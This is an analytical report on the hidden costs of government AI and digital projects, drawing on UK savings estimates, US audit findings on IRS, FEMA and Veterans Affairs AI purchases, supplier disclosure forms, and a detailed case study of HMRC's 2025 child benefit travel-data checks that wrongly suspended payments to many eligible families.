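| Full digitisation of UK government services, £1.5bn a year | The gap between online and offline transaction costs | Appeals and the cost of the change | Wrong decisions, large failures |
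| Citizens Advice Scotland's AI system, yearly cost cut from £500,000 to under £30,000 | Yearly running cost | Advisers moved to other work | Set-up, checking of answers, wrong advice |
| Faster occupational licences in Wisconsin, $54m | Wages that workers earned by starting sooner | Shorter waits | Software, staff, licences granted in error |
| Fraud checks on US Medicare and Medicaid claims, $14.6bn | Alleged fraud | About 250 AI models and 500 staff | Cost of the models and staff, honest providers wrongly flagged |

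For the civil service estimate, the Government Digital Service had a language model read 200,000 job descriptions, pick out more than 1.5 million tasks, and score each for how far current AI tools could help with it or take it over. The scores don't measure how long a person would need to check the AI's work. The published figures also mistakenly equate £5.2 billion of productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, which would make each hour worth £1,000. The error is probably in the hours, because the same analysis implies a salary bill of about £21 billion, which makes £5.2 billion a quarter of all staff time.

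Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, is the only example in the table with a running cost for the AI system itself. The apparent saving is over £470,000 a year. However, the system allowed advisers to move from the contact centre to front-line work, so if the £500,000 included their wages, the charity may still be paying them. It has gained valuable capacity, but its total spending may have fallen by much less than the apparent saving.

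In the Medicare and Medicaid example, some of the oversight is visible. About 500 staff and 250 models help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims for each member of staff, so people can look closely at only a small fraction. If each staff member cost an assumed $150,000 a year, the whole team would cost $75 million a year. That is far less than the $14.6 billion in alleged fraud, though the government may recover much less than that amount. Publishing the staff cost would probably have strengthened the case for the system, so a wish to hide unflattering figures can't explain every omitted cost.

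The Wisconsin estimate shows that governments can put a monetary value on effects on people outside the department. Officials counted the wages that nurses, contractors and others earned because their licences arrived sooner. A department could start to price a wrongly stopped benefit in a similar way, from the number of days a claimant went without income. The Beeck Center article argues that a system that wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed, even if it catches more fraud. That is too strict as a general rule, since every system makes some mistakes, as do the staff it replaces. But it is a good reason to publish the number of wrong cut-offs next to the fraud total.

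A cost missing from a summary may still appear in the original business case. Press offices shorten documents, and departments may black out prices that suppliers consider confidential. Reviewers' pay may be included in the general staff budget, and the allowance for a large failure may be held in the department's reserves. The table therefore shows what governments chose to publish, which may differ from what the approvers read. Mentions of risk are just as hard to interpret, because a department can describe a danger at length without estimating its cost.

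### How officials arrived at £45 billion

The most widely quoted British figure comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which put the benefits of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, described this to Parliament as a current loss: "Failure to adopt new technology costs the taxpayer £45 billion a year." A government press release likewise described public services as missing out on the sum. But the £45 billion in potential savings would equal a current loss only if the technology cost nothing to adopt.

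The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, divides the estimate into three parts:

| Source of the saving | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | £36bn |
| Moving services online | £4bn |
| Reducing fraud through digital compliance | £6bn |

The rounded parts add up to £46 billion, and automation accounts for more than three-quarters of it. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes how officials produced the figure, based on a letter from Feryal Clark, then minister for AI and digital government. They scaled up an existing analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to cover the whole public sector. Clark called the £36 billion for automation a conservative estimate and gave an upper bound of £72 billion, which would raise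 the total to £82 billion. She gave no date for the savings beyond "the long term".

Scaling up assumes that work in councils, schools and other public bodies is about as easy to automate as work in the organisations studied. It also depends on what counts as routine. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, Politico used freedom of information requests to obtain the government's estimates for different civil service grades. The government classed 62% of administrative assistants' work as routine and therefore open to automation. But routine work can sometimes need judgement. For example, a clerk who enters benefit claims all day is also the person who notices that an employer has filed the same wages twice.

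The three amounts are gross savings, before subtracting the cost of achieving them. Clark acknowledged that the savings would need substantial investment and that officials still had to work out the cost of implementing the projects. The breakdown in the written answer also has no figure for checking the automated work. If staff had to spend a fifth of the time saved on checking, the £36 billion saving would fall by £7.2 billion, which is more than the entire saving expected from fraud. The fraud saving could shrink too, because the checks that detect fraud will also flag some people who have done nothing wrong.

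Much of the £36 billion is also unlikely to reduce spending. The department said that a sizeable proportion should be cashable, meaning that budgets could fall, but gave no number. In the later civil service estimate, only £1.1 billion of the £6.3 billion was a potential cost reduction, and the rest was time saved. If the same split applied to the £36 billion, about £6 billion would be cashable. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods and cover different workforces.

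In April 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish how the £45 billion broke down by department, how much of it was cash and how much investment it would require. The department replied by pointing to the details already in the review. The government was also asked why it had left the figure out of its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. Darren Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, replied for HM Treasury that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, which is a fair description and more careful than Kyle's.

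Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". Computer Weekly reported that she expected some large savings to come easily, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could be doing something else. Richard Pope, a former civil servant, worried that AI had become synonymous with savings, although older digital methods and better design could also produce them.

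The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) was harsher, listing the "supposed" £45 billion under hype, which it counted among the barriers to digital reform. It argued that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and suggest to them that over-optimism will be rewarded. This matters for ordinary business cases because a team that deducts the cost of reviewers and appeals has to compete for money with teams that don't.

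HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) records £16 billion of efficiencies and savings of every kind, digital or not, including over £10 billion from the health department. To reach £45 billion, digital reform alone would have to save nearly three times that amount, although the totals aren't directly comparable because the £45 billion covers the whole public sector, including local councils. In *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, the Institute for Government calls on ministers to publish as much detail about where savings come from as the previous government did.

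The costs are even harder to check. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, but in October 2026 the government said its financial systems did not allow it to publish yearly figures for what each department and public body spends on digital transformation. The UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that ministers promised only to consider how to improve this "over time". Until the figures are published, nobody outside government can subtract the costs from whatever part of the £45 billion is achieved.

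## What auditors and government buyers report

Audit reports can reveal costs missing from a business case, but few recent audits of government AI address the question directly. Sometimes auditors find that an agency left a cost out of its estimate, and sometimes they find that the agency didn't know the cost. Many audits were about computer security or record-keeping and didn't examine costs, so the absence of a cost finding in them is not evidence that the estimate was complete or incomplete.

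Officials can add an omitted cost to the spreadsheet, but if they don't know how large it is, they first have to measure it, which may take a pilot or a year of good records.

### Costs that agencies left out

The clearest omission comes from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examines how the IRS uses AI. The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. It estimated that the two units most involved had spent over $58 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year. The research and analytics unit later put its spending at over $28 million for 2025 and expected to spend $32 million in 2026, but the IT unit gave no new figure.

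These estimates excluded ongoing maintenance of the AI systems and certain staff costs. According to the IRS, the staff costs alone could add more than 30%, which would raise the $58 million to over $75 million before maintenance. If the IRS counts monitoring as maintenance, as some cost models do, its estimates also leave out part of the cost of oversight.

The figures were estimates of total spending, not business cases for particular systems, so they can't show that anyone approved a system on incomplete numbers. But the IRS still had no full figure for what AI cost, even though two of its AI uses date from 2008.

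One difficulty is deciding which costs belong to which system. IRS officials told GAO that they can trace some costs, such as the salaries of the people who build a model, to a single use. They can't easily do that for computing platforms that many systems share, and the agency also pays for governance and procurement checks across all its AI. Each new system therefore looks cheap. If the platform already exists and has spare capacity, adding a system does cost little. But if every business case leaves out the cost of the platform and the governance staff, an agency can approve twenty systems without comparing their total savings with their total cost.

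An agency also can't estimate the cost of a system that is missing from its records. The IRS first published a list of its AI uses in August 2022, but 43 uses that had already begun didn't reach its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool to spot possible insider threats, but it didn't add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what to include.

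Savings from AI can depend on staff who are not accounted for in the business case. In most of the IRS's tools for detecting fraud and unpaid tax, the software produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to investigate, so a flag brings in money only if someone is free to follow it up. FedScoop reports that one official told GAO the agency could shelve a model trained to flag tax returns because "the program may no longer have staff to conduct the audits". Fewer audits would also produce less data for training future models. A forecast that counts the recovered tax but omits the auditors' pay overstates the return, and a later cut to the audit team could eliminate the saving even if the software worked perfectly.

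GAO heard about a wider pattern of underestimates in a second study, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at the four agencies and the Department of Commerce. GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the results can't be generalised to all federal purchases of AI. The cost findings come from the interviews, since GAO did not check the agencies' cost estimates against what they later spent.

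Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared infrastructure for military AI, told GAO that government buyers often underestimate overall costs. They said buyers count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it over time. Buyers also find it hard to predict what cloud services and computing power will cost, because they are more used to buying hardware. The officials also said that the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't suit AI. A budget based on that approach would put nearly all the upkeep after year five, but a model needs retesting from its first release. This testimony from experienced buyers is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often buyers underestimate costs or by how much.

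Maven, a Defense Department programme that analyses geospatial imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess, has made some progress on the problem. Its officials studied what their AI purchases had cost over time and used the results in a comprehensive estimate that includes sustainment, the cost of keeping a system working after purchase. The department had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly, and officials found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Later contracts added requirements and performance measures.

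Maven's officials could improve their estimate because they had several years of costs to study, which a team buying its first system doesn't have. Even an estimate that covered all of Maven's sustainment could leave out the cost of errors, such as the consequences of a wrongly identified target.

### Costs that buyers find hard to predict

Officials at all five agencies told GAO that AI costs are hard to understand, particularly in a fast-changing market, and that they were unsure how suppliers set their prices. Their agreement is slightly less striking than it sounds, because GAO picked out the difficulties that officials at most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed each one with all five. Some officials may have agreed with complaints they would not have raised themselves.

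A high licence fee is easy to challenge because it appears in the bid, unlike the hours that an agency's own staff spend checking results. The Army, for example, received a proposal to license targeting software for the XM-30, a combat vehicle designed for a very small crew, at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The total would have exceeded $500 million a year, not including the vehicles themselves. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper form of licence.

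Purchasing rules can limit what buyers learn about a supplier's costs. When a US agency buys a commercial product, the supplier generally doesn't have to provide certified cost or pricing data to show that its price is reasonable. The Defense Department can also use "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the normal purchasing regulations and don't always include clauses that let officials examine a contractor's costs. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These routes appeal to agencies because they are faster and more flexible. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology has changed.

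The pricing method also affects how well a buyer can forecast costs. The General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, and chose to pay for usage instead of buying a licence for every employee. It expects most employees to use the chatbots only lightly, so paying for usage should cost less, but the yearly bill is less certain. Demand can rise quickly. Taxpayers had just over 5 million sessions with the IRS's voice bots and chatbots in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025, which would have raised the bill almost fivefold for an agency paying by the session.

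Officials at the General Services Administration also run a set of performance tests on the leading models and compare the results over time. They told GAO they need the results to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Testing can therefore save money by showing that an upgrade isn't worth buying, even though a business case may list testing only as a cost.

Government agencies sometimes receive AI they didn't ask for. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that met no stated requirement. In Britain, the National Audit Office reports that office software comes with AI tools by default and that other products run AI in the background, sometimes without users noticing. These tools may never get a business case of their own. GAO warns that agencies run a greater risk of unexpected cost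 growth and of "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time, when their contracts have no terms specific to AI.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a related problem with a generative AI tool for drafting local plans to reduce disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the tool through an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. It couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award, so it would have had to pay for any such testing itself. FEMA has since retired the tool, but GAO doesn't say why.

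### Experiments that fail without a record

The Department of Veterans Affairs commissioned a system called SoKat to read veterans' survey answers and alert crisis responders to signs of suicidal thinking. It retired the system in January 2023, before full use, because officials judged that SoKat didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. That decision may well have been right, but the officials recorded no lessons, even though the department had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

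FEMA also failed to record what it learned about a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials found that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier, but without a record, colleagues using the same contract elsewhere could have discovered the weakness only by encountering it themselves. FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months, but had retired this tool too by February 2026.

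The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned, but none of the four agencies that bought the 13 systems was collecting such lessons systematically, because their policies didn't require it. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change this. Records of these lessons would give anyone writing a business case some of the missing data on how often similar systems fall short.

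It is less clear whether officials should apply ordinary value-for-money tests to experiments. The National Audit Office considers it "a major flaw" to judge innovation the same way as mature technology. It argues that experiments take longer to produce benefits and fail more often, but that the rewards could be much greater.

A calculation with invented figures supports this view. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of working, and rolling it out would gain £2 million if it works and lose £1 million if it doesn't. The expected value is minus £100,000, so the rollout would fail an ordinary appraisal. But suppose a £200,000 pilot would reliably show whether the tool works. The department would roll it out only if the pilot succeeded, so the expected value would rise to £400,000, which is 30% of £2 million minus the cost of the pilot. The pilot is therefore worth paying for, even though it will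 probably show that the tool doesn't work.

That result depends on the department stopping if the pilot goes badly. If it rolls out the tool regardless, the expected value falls to minus £300,000, because it has paid for the pilot and ignored the results. The pilot also has to measure both errors and staff time saved, because it will probably end before any appeals are heard. A pilot should therefore face a lighter test than a rollout, as long as officials apply the full test, including oversight and redress costs, before they expand it.

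The National Audit Office's remark that promised savings are "not yet borne out" comes from the same guide, which cites only "external evidence" for it. Because the guide is advice for audit committees, it carries less weight on this point than an audit, such as the office's investigation of child benefit checks. But it sensibly explains that speeding up one earlier step may not finish a case any sooner if the case still has to wait for an approval or somebody's judgement.

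The office suggests that committees ask whether there is a "robust, planned and resourced testing regime", which would bring up at least part of the cost of oversight. None of its suggested questions covers the cost of correcting wrong decisions.

The office also identifies a cost that a department can face without buying any AI. People outside government can use AI to send more applications and correspondence, some legitimate and some poor or fraudulent, and staff have to deal with all of it. If claimants start using AI to write appeals, more people with a good case will probably appeal, and more people without one may too. A department that estimates redress costs from its past appeal rate would then set aside too little, whether it kept its existing process or adopted a new system. A business case comparing the two should therefore use the higher rate for both.

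### Audits that set out to examine something else

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reported on how the agency manages the risks of "high-impact" AI. Federal guidance uses the term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of the five AI uses in the audit's example had no documentation of data testing. The inspector general found that staff had been checking the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. The audit is therefore evidence of missing records, but it does not show that the IRS left the cost of testing out of its budget.

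Missing records can still be expensive. If the person who ran an undocumented test leaves, a successor may have to repeat it, and GAO had already found that staff cuts left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools. A manager also can't use an undocumented test to estimate how many hours to budget for the next one.

The inspector general warned that poor data could lead to "significant financial losses", but Bracken reports no estimate of those losses. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that in some cases the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of its AI. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026. Officials who haven't assessed what could go wrong with a system are unlikely to have a reliable estimate of what failure would cost.

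The same inspector general had looked at the IRS's chatbots earlier in the year. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the agency's performance data were so unreliable that it couldn't tell whether the chatbots worked well, so their benefit was unknown. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked taxpayers two survey questions and told them that the agency was collecting their answers to improve the service. But IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

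The British unit costs for moving services online suggest which missing data matter most. If a phone call costs £4 and an online session costs 25p, a taxpayer who tries the chatbot and then calls anyway costs the agency £4.25. If every chatbot user would otherwise have called, the chatbot saves money unless more than about 94% of them still call. Wrong answers threaten the saving more. A taxpayer who acts on one may file an incorrect return, which the agency then has to correct, perhaps after dealing with an appeal. A satisfaction survey would miss many of these cases, because people who receive a confident wrong answer may leave satisfied.

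Other inspectors general have examined security and safety. The stated objective of USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) was to check whether the US Department of Agriculture had put cybersecurity controls in place for its critical AI systems. MeriTalk reports that the department had missed an April 2026 deadline for minimum risk management practices on those systems, and the inspector general concluded that it had put adopting AI ahead of security and governance controls. An audit with that objective can't show whether the department had budgeted for the controls, but it does show that a department can postpone them, which makes its AI appear cheaper to run than it is until the controls are in place.

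The Veterans Affairs inspector general examined AI chat tools used by clinical staff and found that leaders' "emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions". The department had prioritized rapid access, FedScoop reports, and the inspector general judged its risk management insufficient for tools with such serious uses. Managers who regard checks mainly as bureaucracy have little reason to budget much for them in a business case. But the finding concerns the leaders' priorities and is not evidence of what they budgeted.

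### What suppliers tell buyers

Buyers depend on suppliers for much of the information they would need to estimate these costs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that American state and local governments use to collect this information. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, asks suppliers to complete this "AI FactSheet", which has 23 open questions about how a system works, what data its developers used and how well it performs. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

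They scored the forms from 1 to 3 on how much useful information each contained. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. 22 forms got the lowest score for their information on training data. Performance results were missing from 21 forms, 18 of which mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving any numbers. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on publicly available data, so buyers couldn't easily compare products.

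Even when a supplier gives an overall accuracy figure, a buyer can't estimate redress costs from it, because it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong. One supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppose a fraud-detection supplier reported the same figure, and a department used its software on 100,000 claims, of which 10,000 were overpaid. Software that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but save nothing. Software that flagged all 10,000 overpaid claims and another 10,000 correct ones would also be 90% accurate, but putting the wrong flags right could cost up to £3 million, at the £300 each used in the earlier example.

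Some suppliers answered the question about performance with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Kuehnert and colleagues found that these answers rarely came with tests that would expose a system's limits or potential harms. An official could enter the time reduction in a business case as a saving, but without such tests would have nothing to enter for the cost of errors.

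Suppliers were reticent partly because they worried about legal risk and about giving information to competitors. The coalition also publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and several suppliers treated them as advertising; one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, leaving each government to judge whether the answers are accurate. If anything, the sample probably makes the market look better than it is, because all the suppliers had chosen to fill in a form. The researchers worked as volunteers within the coalition, which gave them unusual access but made them less detached than outside evaluators.

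Fuller answers would help only buyers who could interpret them. Kuehnert and colleagues cite interview research in which Johnson and colleagues found that American government agencies struggle to make sense of suppliers' responses to forms like this one. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs similarly told GAO that they had too little technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing between suppliers of software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims. Some buyers also see little need for the detail. One city finance specialist interviewed by the researchers wanted to know how the AI solved the problem and didn't care about the programming.

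Agencies and suppliers can become more open as they get to know each other. One agency's privacy specialist said a supplier had given an honest, imperfect answer because it knew the question wasn't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation, followed by further questions and independent tests.

One supplier wrote that it deals with biased results through "a mandatory human review process". The buyer needs to find out who does the reviewing. If the agency's own staff do it, the supplier's safeguard depends on labour that the agency pays for, and the bid price is lower than the cost of using the system safely.

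## The UK child benefit checks of 2025

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using airline passenger records to find people who still claimed child benefit after moving abroad. By the end of October it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, most of whom were eligible. HMRC had run a pilot and forecast a return beforehand, and auditors later examined both, so officials' expectations can be compared with the results. The system used data matching, not machine learning, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made every decision to suspend a payment.

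### Matching travel records to claims

Child benefit costs £13.3 billion a year and goes to about 6.9 million families, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's 16th birthday. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years.

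For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office checked these against the passenger lists that airlines submit before departure, and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks during the previous year. The airlines' lists include passengers who booked a flight but never took it. The pilot also left out ferries and Channel Tunnel trains, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

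HMRC knew it couldn't tell from the travel records where anyone lived, so its experienced compliance officers first looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. A claimant who still had a job in the UK had probably not emigrated, so HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. The officers had to use judgement, because a company pension or an international employer can make the tax records misleading, and the system doesn't cover self-employed people. In the remaining cases, HMRC stopped the payments immediately, asked for proof of residence, and ended the claim if the claimant didn't reply.

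### The pilot and the forecast

The employment check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million of incorrect payments. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, 15 investigators ran the pilot, or about £1 million in prevented payments per investigator.

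From these results, HMRC forecast that a full rollout would find around 75,000 ineligible claims and save £366 million over the five years to 2029-30. Including some smaller measures, it forecast gross savings of £389 million at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14:1. The Cabinet Office and HM Treasury usually expect a return of at least 3:1 from work on fraud and error, although HM Treasury generally advises against threshold ratios.

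HMRC expected to save £128 million in the first year of checks, far more than the £10 million to £30 million a year it had originally estimated losing to claimants who had left the country. The original estimate covered losses within a single year and left out the later payments that a check would prevent. The first-year forecast comes to about £6,250 per ineligible claim, more than four years of payments for one child at the 2026-27 rate of £27.05 a week. Counting several years is reasonable if nobody would otherwise have checked the claim until the child turned 16, but it overstates the saving for any family that would soon have reported the move or come home.

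The £28 million looks tight. Civil Service World reports that HMRC received funding for 180 new staff to expand its checks. If the £28 million had to pay for all of them for five years, it would provide about £31,000 per person per year, leaving little beyond wages.

### How a staffing shortage removed the check

HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of compliance work on tax credits, a benefit that closed in April 2025. When they weren't available in time, it used temporary staff. It judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, by which time a claimant's payments would have stopped.

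Operational staff, analysts and policy officials made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had not appointed a senior responsible owner for the scheme, and its internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. The forecast of 14:1 was still based on a pilot in which experienced officers had screened every match. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it can't staff a scheme as planned. A department using machine learning would have the same problem if only experienced staff could interpret the software's flags.

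The cross-government board that oversees data sharing to tackle fraud and debt gave final approval in July, two months after the workshop. HMRC didn't tell the board about the change because it considered the check an internal matter. The board's remit mainly covered whether the sharing was lawful, proportionate and secure, so it didn't examine in detail how HMRC would treat claimants. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about a major change between a pilot and a rollout.

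HMRC also began sending an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably most of those affected. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began. A family could therefore come under suspicion for an absence that ended before the child was born.

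HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased and journalists and MPs raised concerns. Complaints about child benefit had not risen, so HMRC would have missed the problem if it had relied on them alone. It brought back a simplified employment check, let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

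### Pilot and rollout compared

HMRC's percentages for the two stages aren't comparable, because HMRC removed people with jobs from the pilot before it started counting. The National Audit Office recalculated both as shares of all the matches investigated. The last row below shows the number of eligible claimants whose payments stopped.

| | Pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
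| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible, but payments stopped | 1,411 (34%) | 14,156 (59%) |

HMRC says the fall from 54% to 38% was due to phone confirmation, which probably made it easier for claimants to pass. The simplified employment check also favoured claimants, and the longer travel period may have caught more people who had since come home. Moving the employment check to a later stage can't explain the fall, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared.

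Moving the check increased the number of eligible families who lost their payments. The full check removed 13% of matches in the pilot, which would have been about 3,000 cases in the rollout, while the simplified check cleared 5,327. The change therefore probably caused between 3,000 and 5,300 of the wrongful suspensions. At least 8,800 other families would have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. In the pilot, which HMRC considered a success, it had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants in the same way.

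Neither the eligible nor the ineligible total is exact. Some people who confirmed their eligibility by phone may have left the country. HMRC also ended claims when people didn't reply, and some of those people may simply have missed the letter.

The results were worst in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from a local airport and return through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. PublicTechnology reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs the pilot may have been too small to reveal the problem, since it had probably covered only 140 cases in Northern Ireland. But 140 cases would have been enough to reveal an error rate near 90% if someone had counted them separately. The employment check may have hidden the problem in the pilot by removing many of these people before HMRC opened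 an enquiry.

### Why the 71% figure changed

In early 2026 John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs that payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, which he gave as 71%. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which announced a parliamentary inquiry, put the share at "over 70%".

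HMRC later revised the figures. In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) gave new totals for December as well as the position in July:

| | End of December, as first reported | End of December, revised | 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, or payments resumed | 17,048 | 12,800 | 14,400 |
| Ineligible | 1,109 | 1,000 | 9,300 |
| Still open | 5,600 | 10,000 | 100 |

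Timing explains part of the difference. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, while HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. In the revised count, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 39% of those closed by July.

Timing can't explain all of the difference, though. Even if all 5,600 open cases had proved ineligible, the original figures would have given about 6,700 ineligible claims, not 9,300. HMRC corrected its data in March after further quality checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The first count may also have included families whose payments had resumed before HMRC reached a final decision. The best current figure is that HMRC wrongly flagged 61% of the closed cases.

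The National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a much lower number of eligible claimants, "over 8000". That number apparently leaves out the 5,327 people cleared by the employment check, although HMRC had stopped their payments too. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, replied for HM Treasury in January that HMRC couldn't completely separate those cleared by the employment check from those who had sent in evidence, so the split between the two groups is less certain than the total.

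### Savings, costs and the 3:1 minimum

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the year. The saving per ineligible claim was roughly £6,300, about what HMRC had expected, but it found only about 9,500 such claims instead of 20,475. If 54% of all 23,794 matches had turned out to be ineligible claims, as in the pilot, the rollout would have saved about £80 million. The lower rate therefore explains about £20 million of the shortfall. The other £48 million would have had to come from enquiries that HMRC never opened.

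In June 2026 HMRC still expected its long-term savings to be broadly unchanged, but by September Marks expected them to fall below the £350 million estimated in 2024. To limit the reduction, HMRC is considering a longer travel period again, this time with a safeguard for absences that ended before the claim began.

A second rollout began in March 2026 with more checks and far fewer cases. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. That share may rise as the slower cases close, as it did in the first rollout. But the scheme has yet to reduce the overall loss. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) puts child benefit fraud and error at £270 million, the same as the year before, and Marks doesn't expect to see an effect until the 2027-28 accounts.

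The costs are less clear. When the auditors reported in June, HMRC had not yet produced revised figures for the cost of running the scheme and fixing what had gone wrong. It planned to update its estimates for the Autumn Budget, which took place on 28 October. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the official forecast published with the Budget, includes an update on selected earlier measures, but not on the child benefit checks.

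That update does describe another scheme whose savings depend on staff. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to hire 900 more people to review benefit claims, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) included the resulting savings in its forecast. The OBR then learned that the government would not fund those staff beyond 2028-29, but it was too late to change the forecast.

HMRC's forecast leaves a lot of room for extra costs. With savings of £389 million, costs could rise by about £102 million, from £28 million to £130 million, before the return fell to 3:1. If savings over the five years fall short by the same proportion as in the first year, they will total about £182 million. The return on the original £28 million would then be 6.5:1, and costs could rise by only £33 million before it fell to 3:1.

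Correcting errors on the scale of the first rollout would probably cost much less than that. At £300 each, the invented figure from the earlier worked example, correcting the 14,400 wrong flags would cost £4.3 million. Adding this to the £28 million would lower the original forecast from 14:1 to about 12:1. The scheme could still be a good investment for the state, even though about three in five of the families it investigated were eligible.

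### What claimants lost

In its equality assessment, HMRC had predicted that its checks would affect some eligible families. It expected these to be less than 1% of recipients, which could still mean tens of thousands of families, and expected a "small additional administrational burden" for each. HMRC thought this better than asking all 6.9 million families to confirm their eligibility regularly. Its argument is weakened by the income that affected families lost while they filled in the form. In media reports, some described financial hardship and distress, and some found the demands for bank statements and medical records intrusive.

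Little of this appears in HMRC's accounts. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. The total averages 22p across all 14,400 eligible families. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low levels of compensation and complaints. But it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and a parent who has just spent weeks gathering documents may not want to start another claim.

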